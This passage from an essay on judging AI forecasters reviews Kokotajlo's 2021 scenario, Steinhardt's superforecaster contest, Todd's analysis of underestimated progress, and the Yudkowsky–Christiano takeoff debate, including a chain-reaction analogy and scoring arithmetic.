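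The transcript also shows that Yudkowsky was much less sure of the hypothesis's significance in 2021 than he was after the proof came out. He then called it "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning of dangerously advanced AI, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 2021 he thought it might prove "unfairly targetable" by existing methods that were still far from AGI, and he wanted to bet on it partly because he suspected it would be proved early. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and other people had used the hypothesis as an example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the solar system into computers in order to prove it, but that story is about a badly chosen goal and doesn't predict that a proof would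 come shortly before dangerous AI.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. He wrote down his best guess for the next year, assumed it had come true, and continued year by year. The story came out more than a year after GPT-3 and more than a year before ChatGPT. It is therefore evidence of how well he understood where the language-model paradigm would go, but not of whether he foresaw its arrival.

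The magazine Asterisk went through the results with him in Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Claim in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million | True |
| Models write "notes to self" before answering, and several models check one another's work | True of reasoning models and agent frameworks |
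| In 2024, no substantially bigger models appear and the chip shortage eases | Companies trained some bigger models, and the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology | Mostly false |
| In 2025, agents browse the web and use computers, after training on games such as Diplomacy | The agents arrived, but developers trained them on mathematics, code and web research |
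| In 2026, AI assistants arrive and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | True, and he underestimated the number of users |
| AI has not raised economic growth by 2026 | True so far |

Kokotajlo did best on the models themselves and worse on chip factories and politics. For 2025 he wrote that "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and that developers would make them run for longer before they answered. He also expected learning from text and learning from reward to merge, but he wrongly thought developers would simply add games to the training.

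He admits that some of the predictions were too vague to judge and that he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. On propaganda, he first suggested that the effect might be as large as he predicted but hidden, then conceded that he was probably wrong. The concession matters because no evidence could disprove the prediction if its effect were allowed to be hidden.

The story contains no probabilities, so its score depends on the ones readers supply. Suppose Kokotajlo would have given each claim 60%, and an informed reader at the time 20%. Each success then adds 1.6 bits to his score relative to the reader's, and each failure subtracts 1 bit, so he outscores the reader even if only half the claims come true. If the reader would have said 50%, a success adds only 0.26 bits and a failure subtracts 0.32, so he has to be right more than 55% of the time to outscore the reader.

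Thane (2025), commenting on LessWrong, found Kokotajlo's story surprisingly prescient but wondered whether it would have looked ordinary to someone immersed in the subject in 2021. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. He may therefore have shown little foresight relative to those insiders, though he showed a great deal relative to the public. He still deserves credit for publishing a view that most people could not have read elsewhere.

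Thane also asked whether Kokotajlo's advantage came from predicting unusually well or from paying attention to the right things when few others did. Another commenter thought these were the same skill. They may be, but the distinction matters for his later forecasts, because an advantage that comes from following a neglected subject shrinks once many others follow it too.

### How surprised everyone else was

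*Language models surprised us*, a 2023 article by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence, collects what forecasters had expected of language models. Its most useful evidence comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021. He asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how the best model would score a year later on two sets of test questions. MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, and MATH consists of problems from contests for strong school students.

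| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had thought any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. Nearly all of the published gain on MATH came from a single paper, which appeared one day before the deadline. Such a jump fits Yudkowsky's view of progress better than Christiano's, although one test that few people had worked on is weak evidence for either.

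Steinhardt learned from the surprise. He forecast both tests again a year later, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges. Other forecasters didn't adjust enough. In a tournament in late 2022, superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. By 2023, companies had already spent more than $100 million on a single run, as in Kokotajlo's story.

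Cotra and Piper also report a survey from 2016, the year of Christiano's essay, in which machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Their dates were reasonable overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming faster. For example, they thought AI would write a simple sorting program in about 2026, and it could by 2021. The survey suggests that a forecaster in 2016 could have stood out by favouring language over games.

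Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

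Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but he still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. He thinks his forecast was too low partly because he assumed that the faster pace of progress since 2024 would slow halfway back to the old trend.

The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". His forecast may have been no bolder than the researchers'. Someone with a median of 2054 who gave AI the same chance of success each year until it succeeded would also have put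 the chance by the end of 2027 at about 7%.

These results make it harder to credit someone just for having expected fast progress. If every question in a set turns out faster than the crowd expected, a person who always says "sooner" will win on all of them without knowing anything about the individual subjects, so twenty such wins are closer to one success than to twenty. The 2016 survey is a better test because that person would have lost on games and robotics.

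Forecasters can also be judged on their predictions about society. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the transformation of the world they also predicted hasn't happened. This is a fair complaint against some forecasters, but not against Kokotajlo or Todd, who both expected little effect on the economy by now.

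### Do scores miss the ideas that matter?

Most forecasting questions that can be settled within a few years are narrow. Someone could answer many of them correctly by studying test results, without ever having an important idea. People who do have important ideas may have no opinion about next year's scores. For example, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the world would have years of warning, but the bet they made was about the Mathematical Olympiad.

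For Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff, this objection is largely right. When Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's case for a slow takeoff, he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron releases $k$ new ones on average. If $k$ is 0.999, one neutron leads to

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} = 1{,}000$$

neutrons in total, and the reaction dies out. If $k$ is 1.001, it is expected to grow without limit. Someone who has measured only reactions below 1 has never seen an explosion, and a good record of predicting their size is little evidence that there won't be one. Similarly, Christiano could be right about every year before AI can improve itself and wrong about the next month.

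But if Yudkowsky's theory makes the same predictions as Christiano's for the years before takeoff, he can't cite those years as proof that people who reason like Christiano keep being surprised. Christiano told him that it would be fine for them to agree about the present and disagree about AGI, but that the position was then symmetrical. Yudkowsky's theory could still be true, but an outsider would have to judge it by his argument rather than his record.

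Forecasting scores also don't measure the ability to think of new questions. While writing his story, Kokotajlo had to decide how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to answer. He says nobody had asked about this yet, so no forecasting site could have scored him on it. Writing a scenario is a good way to find such questions, and forecasters can then assign probabilities to the possible answers.

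But a large idea can still be made precise enough to score. In 2016 someone could have asked whether, ten years later, the AI best at ordinary office work would have done most of its learning by predicting text. That question covers almost all of the dispute about language models, and it would have been no harder to settle than many questions on Metaculus. Legg would probably have given a lower probability than Irving, because Legg was interested in learning from many environments and Irving believed that language is enough. It is unclear from Christiano's essay what he would have said.
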